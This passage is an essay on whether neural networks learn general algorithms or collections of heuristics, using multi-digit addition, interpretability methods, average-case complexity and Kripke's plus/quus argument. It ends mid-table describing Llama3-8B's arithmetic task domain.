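# Generality as a Matter of Degree: Algorithms, Heuristics and the Inputs They Cover

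## Two accounts of how a trained network solves a task

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, rather than on step-by-step instructions from a programmer. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the network's outputs match the examples in its training data. This produces a program that performs a task, but no description of how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how by examining and altering the network's internal states. They often ask whether a network has learned a general algorithm for its task or a collection of heuristics that together give mostly right answers.

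Addition is a common test case for this question because the right answer is never in doubt and schoolchildren know a procedure that always reaches it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) calls multi-digit addition an important testbed for distinguishing memorized patterns from reasoning procedures that generalize. Suppose a network receives two whole numbers below 1,000 and has returned the correct sum in every case checked. How might it produce those sums?

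The network could be looking up stored answers. There are a million ordered pairs of such numbers, so a complete table would need a million entries, or about half that if the network ignored their order. A language model with billions of weights might be able to store a table of that size.

A trained network could be combining partial rules. Given 36 + 59, one rule might place the sum near 92, while another determines that its last digit is 5. Neither rule gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) cite a finding of this kind about Claude 3.5, an Anthropic language model, in their philosophical survey of the field, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*.

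The network could instead be running one procedure, such as the column addition taught in school: add the units, write down the last digit of the sum, carry the rest, and repeat in the next column to the left. The same steps work for 36 + 59 and for 226 + 68.

These three networks look the same on the inputs anyone has checked. *Learned competence* means both what a trained network can do on a task and the internal process it uses, and the dispute is about the process.

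### Terms

The *task domain* is the set of inputs on which an investigator judges the network's outputs against a target function. Here the domain is all pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and the target function is their sum. The investigator chooses the domain, and nothing inside the network marks its boundaries.

A *general algorithm* is a single procedure that gives the right answer across the whole task domain and can be described without reference to particular inputs. A *heuristic* is a rule that applies to only some inputs, or that favours the right answer without determining it. "Two even numbers have an even sum" is a heuristic in both senses, since it applies to a quarter of the pairs and leaves hundreds of possible answers. A stored answer is an extreme heuristic by this definition, because it determines the answer completely but only for one input. The three possible mechanisms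 therefore yield only two accounts, since the lookup table and the partial rules both count as heuristics, though they differ considerably in how many inputs each rule covers.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a task. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the components are mainly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, blocks of neurons that process the information at each position. Finding a circuit does not show which account is true. Beckmann and Queloz treat circuits as the evidence that networks learn general rules, but the best-known case for heuristics is also based on a circuit, whose neurons were found to follow many small rules.

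These definitions are less sharp than they look. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat "computational model" as a concept that has clear examples, such as Turing machines and Python programs, but no defining conditions, and they deliberately leave "algorithm" open-ended. A table of a million sums could also be written as a Python program. It isn't a general algorithm, because a general algorithm must be describable without listing inputs, but procedures can meet that requirement to different degrees. Column addition with one special case for sums that contain a 7 is still mostly column addition, but it is hard to say whether the same is true with ten thousand special cases.

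### Three ways of testing a claim

The simplest test looks only at the network's outputs. Investigators give the network inputs that were not in its training data, because a lookup table would have no entry for them. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small transformers to add and subtract the digits 0 to 9 and withheld the four problems that combine 5 with 7. At its best point in training, the smallest network, with about 1,460 weights, solved the withheld problems in 40 attempts out of 40. Three larger networks failed every attempt, as a lookup table would. When the test was extended to numbers up to 19, the small network got 0% of the new additions right, and Barron and White concluded that it had learned no general arithmetic procedure. Its training had included no two-digit operands, so the unfamiliar layout may explain part of the failure. Success on new inputs is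 evidence against a pure table, but it doesn't identify the rule the network is using, because many different rules give the same answers to four held-out problems.

The other two tests examine the network's internals, and one of them relies on *causal abstraction*. An algorithm has intermediate variables, such as a partial sum or a carried digit. Each has a causal role, meaning that some quantities determine it and later quantities depend on it. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when parts of the network play the same roles, so that changing one of those parts affects the output just as changing the matching variable would affect the algorithm's result. The algorithm leaves out nearly everything about the individual neurons but still correctly predicts the effects of interfering with them. The mapping from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network is called the *alignment*.

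An alignment can pair a variable with a pattern of activity across many neurons, since networks tend to spread information out. Geiger and colleagues describe a case in which researchers could find the variables of a simple algorithm only after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which amounts to reading the layer along new axes. But the mapping needs some limit. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves it if mappings can be arbitrarily complex. A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm therefore means little unless we know what kind of alignment was allowed.

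An *interchange intervention* checks a particular alignment. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with an imagined network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the partial sum at a certain location, and then adds the third. To check this, an investigator runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the state at that location, then runs it on 1, 2 and 3 and, partway through, overwrites the location with the recorded state. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3, which is 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the location has no bearing on the answer, and an output of 15 that it carries the total of all three numbers. Investigators repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs, and the share of swaps that give the output expected from the algorithm is the *interchange intervention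 accuracy*, or IIA. This is a stricter test than probing. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a quantity off the network's internal states, and it can succeed even where the network doesn't use that quantity.

In *ablation*, investigators remove a component's contribution, by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs, and record what changes. For example, they might silence the neurons that respond to an even first number and see whether accuracy falls further on sums that begin with an even number than on other sums. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) ran experiments of this form in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They also did the reverse, replacing everything outside a proposed circuit with averages and measuring how strongly the network still favoured the correct answer. They call this score the circuit's faithfulness, and it runs from 0 (every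 component averaged out) to 1 (the intact network).

Ablation alone shows that a component matters but reveals little about what it computes. Removing a page from a table of sums causes wrong answers, and so does removing the carrying step from column addition. The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. Removing the page affects only the sums printed on it, while removing the carrying step affects every sum that needs a carry and no others.

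### Why two options are too few

Nikankin and colleagues ask whether language models answer arithmetic questions with robust, reusable algorithms or by memorizing their training data. They attribute the arithmetic of four language models to a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many simple rules that each make fitting answers more likely, and conclude that this mechanism lies "somewhere in the middle". In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a short conference talk, Belinkov (2025) described the same result as "kind of in between" memorization and generalization. Belinkov co-wrote the paper, so the talk is not independent confirmation, but it does show that the researchers behind the best-known case for heuristics do not regard their finding as supporting one option over the other.

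"In the middle" can mean two things, though. A bag of heuristics might be a third kind of mechanism, distinct from both a table and an algorithm, or it might be one of many points on a line between them. The paper's abstract, which uses the word "neither", fits the first reading. Its conclusions describe the bag as a combination of many memorized rules, which fits the second. Only the second reading supports a continuum, which needs something that varies along it. An obvious candidate is the number of inputs each rule covers. For pairs of numbers below 1,000, a table entry covers one input, a rule for sums from 150 to 180 covers about five thousand, the rule about two even numbers covers a quarter of a million, and column addition covers the full million.

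Other work questions whether memorizing and generalizing are strict alternatives. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorized noisy training examples while still generalizing to clean ones, and found that the circuit for generalizing appeared to lie inside the circuit for memorizing. If that holds more widely, it makes little sense to ask which of the two a network does, because it uses the generalizing circuit to memorize. *Learned or Memorized* (2026), a study of models that write code, concludes that memorization and generalization form a spectrum. Its evidence is how sensitive the models were across tasks and benchmarks, so it bears on behaviour more than on mechanism.

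Studies of addition reach contradictory conclusions. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that earlier research supports both generalization and something like a lookup table. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) conclude that three mid-sized language models add using a single algorithm. One of the models they discuss, GPT-J, is also among the four in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics.

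Interchange interventions also give partial results. In the main experiment of their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues studied a network, built on the language model BERT, that judged the logical relation between pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The network was right on about 88% of unseen pairs. They compared its inner workings with a step-by-step logical procedure for the task and found that the network partially realized the procedure's causal structure. A weaker network, right on 46% of pairs, showed no such structure.

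### The graded claim and the case against it

According to the graded claim, which is a literal reading of such results, a general algorithm and a collection of heuristics are two ends of a continuum, and a network's learned ability can fall anywhere between them. Its position depends on which inputs we count, how heavily we weight them, and how much error we allow.

Existing work supports this view in parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the best support for the part about inputs. They point out that researchers rarely have more than a partial description of what a task includes, and that a variable located inside a network may exist only on the narrow set of inputs used to look for it. They imagine a child who can judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child then fails with a pair of arrows, they would say that whatever represented "sameness" in the child's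 head represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain. On error, they note that the theory of causal abstraction extends to approximate cases, in which a network departs from an algorithm on some inputs. They also take seriously the idea that a simple algorithm with a few mismatches may explain more than a complicated one with none. The claim that algorithms and heuristics form a scale is a further inference from these points, not one they make themselves.

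A scale of generality must measure more than the percentage of correct answers. The table with a million entries scores 100% on its domain, as column addition does, but the two belong at different points on the scale. Their positions should depend on how wide a range of inputs each rule covers, or on how far a proposed description of the internal process holds. Measuring either requires testing the network's internals as well as its behavior.

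The opposing view is that a difference in kind remains, however finely one measures. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) state it most strongly in *Exactness at Inference*. They call a model exact when the representation it computes with has the same structure as the process that generated the data, and they argue that no amount of accuracy can substitute for this. In one of their examples, a network of twelve units trained to trace a circle produces a twelve-cornered polygon whose radius is off by up to 0.08. More units would shrink the error, but the output would still be a polygon, and the error grows outside the region where the training data lay. They argue that rounding the output to a clean answer does not help, because the fitted approximation still produced it.

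Beckmann and Queloz hold that a network reaches what they call principled understanding when it stops relying on memorized facts and runs one procedure for an entire class of inputs. Their main example is grokking, a late and abrupt shift from memorizing to generalizing that researchers have observed in small networks. They support a boundary only in part, since they also hold that large language models normally solve a problem through many partial mechanisms at once. The boundary is easier to see in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), where networks read a stream of ones and zeros and report whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. After a first phase of fitting the examples, a merging phase could leave a network that was right on streams of any length, which is impossible for a finite table.

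So the two sides can agree on every measurement and still disagree. Suppose we knew, for each domain and each error tolerance, exactly how well "column addition" describes a given network. A defender of the graded claim would say that nothing is left to find out about whether the network "really" runs the algorithm. Rocha and colleagues would say that we still have to explain what causes those results, and that the cause is a structure the network either has or lacks.

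## Generality defined by an input distribution and an error tolerance

Measurements of that kind depend on what counts as an error. Let N be the network, f the target function and x an input. An *input distribution*, written D, gives every input in the task domain a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Two tolerances complete the definition: δ is how far a single answer may be from the correct one, and ε is the share of inputs, weighted by D, that may exceed that distance. The network's error under D is the probability that an input drawn according to the weights gets an answer that is too far off:

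err_D(N) = P( |N(x) − f(x)| > δ ), with x drawn from D.

A network is *general for (D, ε, δ)* when err_D(N) ≤ ε. Suppose D gives equal weight to all million pairs of numbers below 1,000, δ is 0 and ε is 1%. A network is general if it returns the exact sum for at least 990,000 pairs. The definition depends only on outputs, so a complete lookup table also satisfies it.

The exact algorithm is the limiting case, where δ is 0 and the error is zero under every D. Such a network must answer every input correctly, because if it were wrong on even one, a distribution with all its weight on that input would give an error of 100%. Zero error under a single distribution is enough to show this if that distribution gives every input some weight, so the choice among such distributions doesn't matter when δ is 0.

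Claims about exact algorithms therefore don't include D. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) explains that they usually consist of a precondition, which is what the algorithm assumes about its inputs, and a postcondition, which is what it then guarantees about its outputs. For sorting, the precondition might be that the input is a finite list of whole numbers, and the postcondition that the output is the same numbers in ascending order. The paper points out that neural networks offer no such guarantee for lists of every size, or even for every list of one size.

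A network might sort every list correctly even if no one can prove that it does. Investigators can check every input if the domain is small, but on a large domain they have to sample, and a sample can support a small ε but never an ε of zero. If 3,000 inputs drawn from D all come out right, an investigator can be 95% confident that the error under D is below about 0.1%.

### Changing the distribution

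A network that gets at least one input right and at least one wrong can have any score from 0% to 100%, depending on how the input distribution D divides its weight between those two inputs. The score is 100% if all the weight is on the input the network gets right, and it falls to 0% as the weight shifts to the other. Calling an inexact network "general" is therefore almost uninformative unless D is specified.

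A simple bound limits what less extreme changes can do. Suppose a second distribution, D′, never gives an input more than c times the weight it has under D, so that D′(x) ≤ c·D(x) for every x. Let B be the set of inputs on which the network is off by more than δ. Its error under D′ is the total weight of B under D′, which gives

err_D′(N) = Σ D′(x) ≤ Σ c·D(x) = c·err_D(N), where both sums run over the inputs in B.

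When c is 20, an error of 1% under D can therefore grow to at most 20% under D′. For example, c is 20 when D′ keeps only a twentieth of the inputs, by weight. If all of the network's errors are among those inputs, they make up 1 percentage point out of 5, so the error under D′ is exactly 20%. To keep the error within ε under every D′ with a given c, a network needs an error of at most ε/c under D.

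The bound does not apply when D′ includes inputs that D leaves out, because then no finite c satisfies the condition. For example, a low error on sums of one-digit numbers does not limit the error on sums of two-digit numbers.

Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, use a more general form of this inequality, which they call domination, to transfer results from one problem to another. They note that the argument relies only on the notion of a "bad" input. The bound therefore holds for any δ, and would also hold if "bad" meant that a proposed algorithm mispredicts what happens inside the network.

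### Three ways of adding

Three hypothetical programs show what the definition measures. Each adds two numbers of n digits, and D makes all ten digits equally likely in every position, independently of the others, so 07 counts as a two-digit number. All three programs work column by column from the right. In the leftmost column they write down the whole total, and elsewhere only its last digit. They differ in how they carry:

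- The *no-carry adder* ignores carries, so it gives 85 for 36 + 59.
- The *short-carry adder* carries 1 into a column when the two digits immediately to the right add up to 10 or more. It takes no account of a carry that those digits themselves receive.
- The *full-carry adder* is the column addition taught in school.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to 9 or less. Ten of these start with 0, nine start with 1, and so on down to one that starts with 9. The other 45 pairs produce a carry. Ten of the 55 add up to exactly 9.

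The no-carry adder is correct only if no column to the right of the leftmost one produces a carry. For two-digit numbers, the units digits must add up to 9 or less, which happens for 55% of pairs. For three-digit numbers, the units and the tens must each add up to 9 or less, which happens for 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of pairs. Each further digit multiplies the accuracy by 0.55.

The short-carry adder fails when one carry depends on another. In 457 + 346, the units add up to 13 and send a carry to the tens. The tens digits, 5 and 4, add up to 9, and the incoming carry makes 10, so the hundreds need a carry too. The adder ignores the incoming carry when it checks whether 5 + 4 reaches 10, so it sends no carry to the hundreds and gives 703 instead of 803.

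The adder's errors therefore begin where a column that sums to exactly 9 is directly to the left of a column that sums to 10 or more, with at least one further column to receive the carry. This pattern cannot occur in two-digit numbers, so the adder always gets them right. In three-digit numbers it can occur in only one place, with probability 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045, so the adder is 95.5% accurate.

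Longer numbers need a recurrence. Let r(k) be the probability that k neighbouring columns contain no such pattern. They are free of it if the first k − 1 columns are, unless the last two columns form it. That exception requires the first k − 2 columns to be free of the pattern, and so has probability 0.045 × r(k − 2). Hence

r(k) = r(k − 1) − 0.045 × r(k − 2), starting from r(0) = r(1) = 1.

The carry out of the leftmost column can't cause a mistake, so the accuracy on n-digit numbers is r(n − 1). For five-digit numbers, this is r(4). Since r(3) = 0.955 − 0.045 = 0.910, r(4) = 0.910 − 0.045 × 0.955 = 0.867.

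| Digits | No-carry adder | Short-carry adder | Full-carry adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 30.25% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.001% | 42.0% | 100% |

With δ = 0 and ε = 5%, the short-carry adder is general for two- and three-digit numbers but not for five-digit ones. It is as exact as school addition on two-digit numbers but fails on some longer ones.

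Changing D while keeping the length fixed matters as much. Suppose D′ keeps only the three-digit pairs whose tens digits add up to 9. These are a tenth of all pairs, so c is 10, and the short-carry adder's error can rise from 4.5% to at most 45% under the bound. It reaches that limit because the adder fails on these pairs whenever the units produce a carry. Shop prices can instead reduce its error to zero. If all prices end in 99, the short-carry adder is always right, though the no-carry adder is always wrong. If they all end in 00, all three programs are always right.

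Inputs can be chosen even-handedly in more than one way, and the choice can change an algorithm's score. The short-carry adder scores 82.6% on six-digit numbers with uniformly random digits. If an investigator instead picks a length from one to six at random and then the digits, short sums get more weight and the adder scores 92.6%. Bogdanov and Trevisan warn of a related effect in complexity theory, where changing the alphabet or duplicating an input hardly affects most worst-case results but can considerably alter the distribution on which average-case results depend.

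### How far off an answer may be

So far δ has been 0. When the no-carry adder misses a carry in a two-digit sum, its answer is off by exactly 10, as when it gives 85 instead of 95. The adder therefore stays at 55% when δ is raised to 9 and reaches 100% when δ is raised to 10.

On three-digit numbers, the no-carry adder's accuracy improves in steps as δ grows. Its answer is off by 10 when it drops a carry from the units, by 100 when it drops one that the tens digits produce by themselves, and by 110 when it drops both. It is right on 30.25% of pairs when δ is 0, 55% when δ is 10, 79.75% when δ is 100, and all of them when δ is 110. When the short-carry adder is wrong on three-digit numbers, it is always off by 100, so a tolerance of 10 doesn't improve its accuracy.

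Setting an error tolerance also requires choosing how to measure distance from the correct answer. For 457 + 346, the no-carry adder gives 793, which is off by 10 and has two wrong digits. The short-carry adder gives 703, which is off by 100 but has only one wrong digit. Which answer is better depends on whether distance means the numerical difference or the number of wrong digits.

A large δ can also make an approximation look exact. A program that rounds every sum to the nearest ten gives the exact sum for only a tenth of pairs, but it is never off by more than 5. With δ at 5, it has zero error under every D, which is why the limiting case requires a δ of 0. The twelve-cornered polygon that Rocha and colleagues do not count as a circle makes no errors within its training region once δ reaches 0.08.

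### Algorithms that may fail on some inputs

Definitions of this form are standard in theoretical computer science. Many practical problems are NP-complete, which means that nobody has found a fast algorithm that solves them correctly on every input, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Average-case complexity asks whether a fast algorithm can still do well on typical inputs. It studies problems paired with a distribution, and Bogdanov and Trevisan call an algorithm *heuristic* for such a pair if the probability of a wrong answer is at most a set amount. They write this amount as δ, which corresponds to ε here. The problems they consider have yes-or-no answers, so the definition doesn't need a tolerance on single answers.

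Bogdanov and Trevisan use "heuristic" to describe a whole algorithm by its error rate. By their definition, the short-carry adder is one heuristic algorithm, and so is a table with some wrong entries. In the dispute about networks, the heuristics are rules, often many together, that each cover only some inputs. Bogdanov and Trevisan do not discuss trained networks, and only their idea of tolerating failure on a small weighted share of inputs also applies to them.

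They also distinguish wrong answers from failures to answer. An *errorless* heuristic algorithm may return a failure symbol on some inputs but never a wrong answer. The short-carry adder becomes errorless on three-digit numbers if it returns the failure symbol for every pair whose tens digits add up to 9. It then leaves 10% of pairs unanswered, where it previously got 4.5% wrong. Replacing the failure symbols with arbitrary answers turns any errorless algorithm into an ordinary heuristic one, so being errorless is the stronger property. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) still uses both versions and refers readers to Bogdanov and Trevisan.

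A *heuristic scheme* goes further, because the user chooses the error rate and the algorithm may take longer to achieve a lower one. A simple example is an adder that works out each carry from the k columns immediately to the right, assuming that no carry enters them. Setting k to 0 gives the no-carry adder, setting it to 1 gives the short-carry adder, and making it large enough to reach the units column gives school addition, so the whole series of programs differs only in k. A mistake requires a column that produces a carry, followed to the left by k columns that each add up to exactly 9, and every extra 9 makes this ten times rarer. On twenty-digit numbers, accuracy rises from 42.0% when k is 1 to 92.6% when k is 2 and 99.3% when k is 3.

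A single cut-off along such a series is hard to justify, as Bogdanov and Trevisan discuss for running time. An algorithm that is fast on 70% of inputs and extremely slow on the rest has a fast median time, but it would be absurd to call it efficient on average. Requiring speed on 99% of inputs would be just as arbitrary. Bogdanov and Trevisan adopt Leonid Levin's definition, which sets no cut-off and requires that the slower the cases are, the rarer they must be. A report on a network can likewise give the network's error for a range of values of δ and several distributions, and leave the choice of ε to the reader.

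For at least one choice of the distribution D, tolerating a small error is almost the same as tolerating none. Levin first established this result, and Bogdanov and Trevisan present a proof by Li and Vitányi. Under this distribution, each additional bit in a string's shortest description halves the string's weight. Suppose a fast algorithm's mistakes carry at most 1/n³ of the weight among strings of length n. If the algorithm makes any mistakes at that length, the first can be described briefly as "the first string of length n on which this algorithm is wrong". For large n, a string with such a short description has more weight than all the mistakes together may have. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm can be wrong on only finitely many strings. It may be impossible to sample efficiently from this distribution, which limits its practical use.

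Veličković and Blundell note that engineers usually fit a real problem to a known class of problems and then use an algorithm for the whole class. They add that the class may be NP-hard even though every case that comes up in practice can be solved quickly. An algorithm fitted to those cases may then be a better choice than one that is correct on the entire class.

Machine learning has its own version in Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives examples drawn from an unknown distribution and must, with high probability, find a rule whose error on further examples from the same distribution is at most ε. "Approximately" refers to that ε, and "probably" allows for an unlucky set of examples. PAC theory requires success for every distribution D, but this doesn't make the learned rule exact, because the learner may find a different rule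 for each distribution, whereas an exact algorithm is a single rule that works for all of them. If the distribution changes after training, the PAC guarantee no longer holds and only the reweighting bound still applies.

### Dispositions that come in degrees

Philosophers face a similar question when they ask what makes a glass fragile. Fragility is a disposition, a property that concerns what a thing would do, even if it never does it. The ability to add is also a disposition, since a network has it even when nobody is asking for a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis: an object is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if it were struck.

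David Manley and Ryan Wasserman list several problems for analyses of this type in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). They call one of them Achilles' heels. In their example, as Vetter recounts it in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* (2011), a sturdy concrete block is not fragile even though it shatters if it lands on a particular corner at just the right angle and force. In the reverse case, a crystal glass is fragile even though it survives one particular kind of fall. Another problem is that one thing can be more fragile than another, while a statement of the form "it would break if dropped" is either true or false.

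On their account, an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases where it is dropped, and context determines which proportion is suitable. For a network, the cases are inputs weighted by D, and the required proportion is 1 − ε. The short-carry adder is like the crystal glass because it adds three-digit numbers correctly except in one kind of case.

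Vetter accepts the central idea but asks what counts as a "suitable" proportion of cases. In everyday talk, a fragile thing might break in 70% of the situations in which someone drops it, but in under 1% of all situations, which include standing in a cupboard. If a suitable proportion can lie almost anywhere between "at least one" and "all", requiring it places hardly any condition on an object. Calling a network "general enough" without stating D and ε has the same problem. Stating them makes the claim definite, but the right choices still depend on the network's purpose. An adder for bank accounts, for example, needs a smaller ε than one for rough estimates.

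She also asks what a single case is, and imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. If a kind of fall counts toward fragility only when the object is certain to break, none does, yet the object is surely fragile. She therefore makes the cases so specific that each includes how chance turns out.

Language models raise this problem because they often choose their output at random from a set of probabilities. A model with a 99% chance of being right on every sum has an error of 1% if we count individual runs, as Vetter's remedy suggests. Bogdanov and Trevisan separate unlucky random choices from bad inputs, and say that a randomized algorithm fails on an input if it is wrong at least a quarter of the time. By that standard, the model fails on no input. The distinction also matters for reweighting. The model's error stays at 1% under every D, and a majority vote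 over repeated independent runs would remove nearly all of its mistakes. Repetition doesn't help an adder that is always wrong on the same 1% of inputs, and some D raises its error to 100%.

### Where the errors fall

Two networks with equal error under D can therefore behave very differently, and a metric for comparing people, animals and AI systems measures part of the difference. It uses a curve showing the share of items answered correctly at each difficulty, h. *Capability*, Ψ, is the area under the curve. *Generality* is high when a subject succeeds on nearly all the easier items and few of the harder ones. If H is the average difficulty of the successes, the spread is √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)), and generality is 1 divided by the spread. When a subject succeeds on everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, H is half of Ψ, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

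For addition, a natural measure of difficulty is the length of the longest carry chain, meaning the number of columns that a carry travels. The length is 0 if there are no carries and 1 if every carry stops in the next column. Each column whose digits sum to 9 and that passes a carry on adds 1. With uniformly random digits, 30.25% of three-digit pairs have a longest chain of 0, 65.25% have 1 and 4.5% have 2. The no-carry adder works only at length 0, the short-carry adder at lengths 0 and 1, and the full-carry adder at every length.

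Each of these curves is a clean step, so by this metric all three adders are perfectly general and differ only in capability. Under the (D, ε, δ) definition, an adder that ignores carries is much less general than one that carries fully. That definition measures generality by how much of the domain a network gets right, while the metric measures it by whether the network's failures are confined to harder inputs.

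The metric can distinguish networks with the same error rate. For example, on three-digit numbers with uniformly random digits, the short-carry adder has an error of 4.5%, and so does a table that holds the right answers for a random 95.5% of input pairs. The table's errors occur at every chain length, so its curve is flat and its generality is lower. On pairs whose tens digits add up to 9, the table is right about 95.5% of the time and the short-carry adder 55%.

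This result depends on how difficulty is measured. If it is measured by the number of digits, the short-carry adder's accuracy declines gradually, from 100% at two digits to 42.0% at twenty, with no clean step. A measure that matches the mechanism makes performance on new inputs much easier to predict. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues regard such prediction as necessary for using AI safely and effectively. If an adder fails on exactly the sums with carry chains longer than k, its error under any D′ is the probability D′ gives those sums, so no bound is needed. An adder that looks back three columns scores 99.3% on twenty-digit numbers with random digits, but fails every time on a test made up of sums like 99,999,999,999,999,999,999 + 1.

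## How the choice of task domain changes the verdict

An input distribution can only weight inputs that someone has already included in the task domain, and an answer can only be wrong relative to a target function. Both were already defined for the three adders, which took whole numbers as inputs and had their sum as the correct answer. For a trained network, the investigator has to supply the domain and the target, because any finite record of the network's answers is consistent with many functions.

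### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about what determines the meaning of a word. He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Faced with 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person may always have used "+" for a different function, *quus*:

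x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as plus. Replying that 125 comes from applying the same function as before doesn't help, because, as Kripke asks in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "who is to say what function this was?" The argument doesn't depend on the number 57, since everyone has some largest number they have added.

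Kripke grants that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about the person must make it false, and he rejects every candidate he considers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists ten of them and stresses that the dispute is not about arithmetic. The sum of 68 and 57 is 125 whatever anyone means by "+", and the sceptic doubts only that "+" stood for the sum.

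Unlike Kripke's speaker, a network that has finished training and always returns its top-scoring answer gives one definite answer to every input it can accept. So there is a fact about which function it computes on those inputs, and investigators can learn more about that function by testing more inputs. Testing all 3,249 pairs of numbers below 57 would not distinguish quus from plus, but testing 68 + 57 would.

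Random sampling from a larger domain catches most functions of this kind. Suppose the break comes at 990 instead of 57. The function then agrees with addition on 98.01% of the million pairs of numbers below 1,000. A sample of 100 random pairs has a 13% chance of missing the difference, and a sample of 1,000 has a chance of about two in a billion. But no sample from this domain can reveal a break at 1,000 or later.

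Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They argue that success on inputs unlike the training data only adds more cases to a finite record, so it can't establish that a model has acquired a rule. They add that we should not expect models to have learned rules from finite use. This second claim doesn't follow from Kripke's argument, which applies equally to people. People also learn addition from finitely many sums and then add longer numbers. The paper's experiments support the claim better, because the addition models they tested were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

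### Replies to the sceptic

An obvious reply is that the speaker would have said 125 if asked, and so was disposed to add. Kripke answers that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, and a function could match addition on every pair a person can handle and give 5 for the rest.

Simon Blackburn compared a person's disposition to add enormous numbers to a glass's disposition to break on Alpha Centauri, which the glass has even though it would decay long before it got there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts, Paul Boghossian rejected the comparison. He argued that the glass could keep its physical nature on Alpha Centauri, but a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. Language models face a similar difficulty because they accept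 only a limited amount of text at once. Asking what a model would do with a sum too long for that limit is asking about a different model.

Defining meaning by dispositions also leaves no room for systematic mistakes. The encyclopedia describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what "+" means to her, she is correctly computing addition without carries. The no-carry adder also omits carries. On two-digit numbers, the same outputs are 55% accurate if the target function is addition and 100% accurate if it is addition without carries.

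Jared Warren tries to defend the dispositional reply by counting only what a speaker says in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether any description of normal situations could exclude every quus-like function without assuming that the speaker means addition. Researchers who study networks avoid this problem by naming the target function themselves. This is legitimate, but it means they assume the target rather than discover it through the test.

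Another reply appeals to simplicity. The philosopher David Lewis argued that addition is a more natural meaning than quaddition, which is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an either-or. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Simplicity may still help to predict what training produces, but a simple procedure can be wrong. For example, the short-carry adder is simpler than school addition because it never passes a carry along, but it fails on 457 + 346.

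Some constraints are strong enough to determine a function from a single example. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that turn one list into another. The main constraint is that deleting certain values from a list before applying the function must give the same result as deleting them afterwards. A companion constraint requires the same for replacing values. If a function obeys both and turns [2, 3] into [3, 2], its output for [2, 4, 3] is already determined. Deleting the 4 leaves [2, 3], so 3 must come before 2 in the output. Deleting the 3 shows that 4 must come before 2, and deleting the 2 shows that 3 must come before 4. The only possible output is [3, 4, 2], and the same reasoning shows that the function reverses lists of any length.

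This works only for someone who already accepts the constraints, and Lewis and colleagues concede that a sceptic could question those too. An investigator would also need to show that a network satisfies the constraints on untested lists. Its behaviour on a finite sample cannot show this, but a proof based on its design might.

In Kripke's own solution, we can say that someone means addition if their answers agree with ours in enough cases, and a community keeps correcting its members when they don't. Barman and colleagues point out that a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of such judgements about fixed cases. They also note that a shared practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't explain how anyone is able to produce them. The practice of arithmetic can therefore supply the target function for a network, but investigators still have to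 discover the network's internal process.

### What "the model can add" leaves open

The claim "the model can add" names a task but doesn't specify its domain. The experiments in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics show how many choices are needed to define one. One of these choices is how a model divides numbers into tokens, the units in which language models receive text. The table gives the settings for Llama3-8B, the model their paper covers most.

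| Choice | Setting | Example outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Number range | Both numbers and the result lie between 0 and 1,000 | 700 + 600 |
| Number of digits | One to three, apart from 1,000 itself | 4,821 + 17 |
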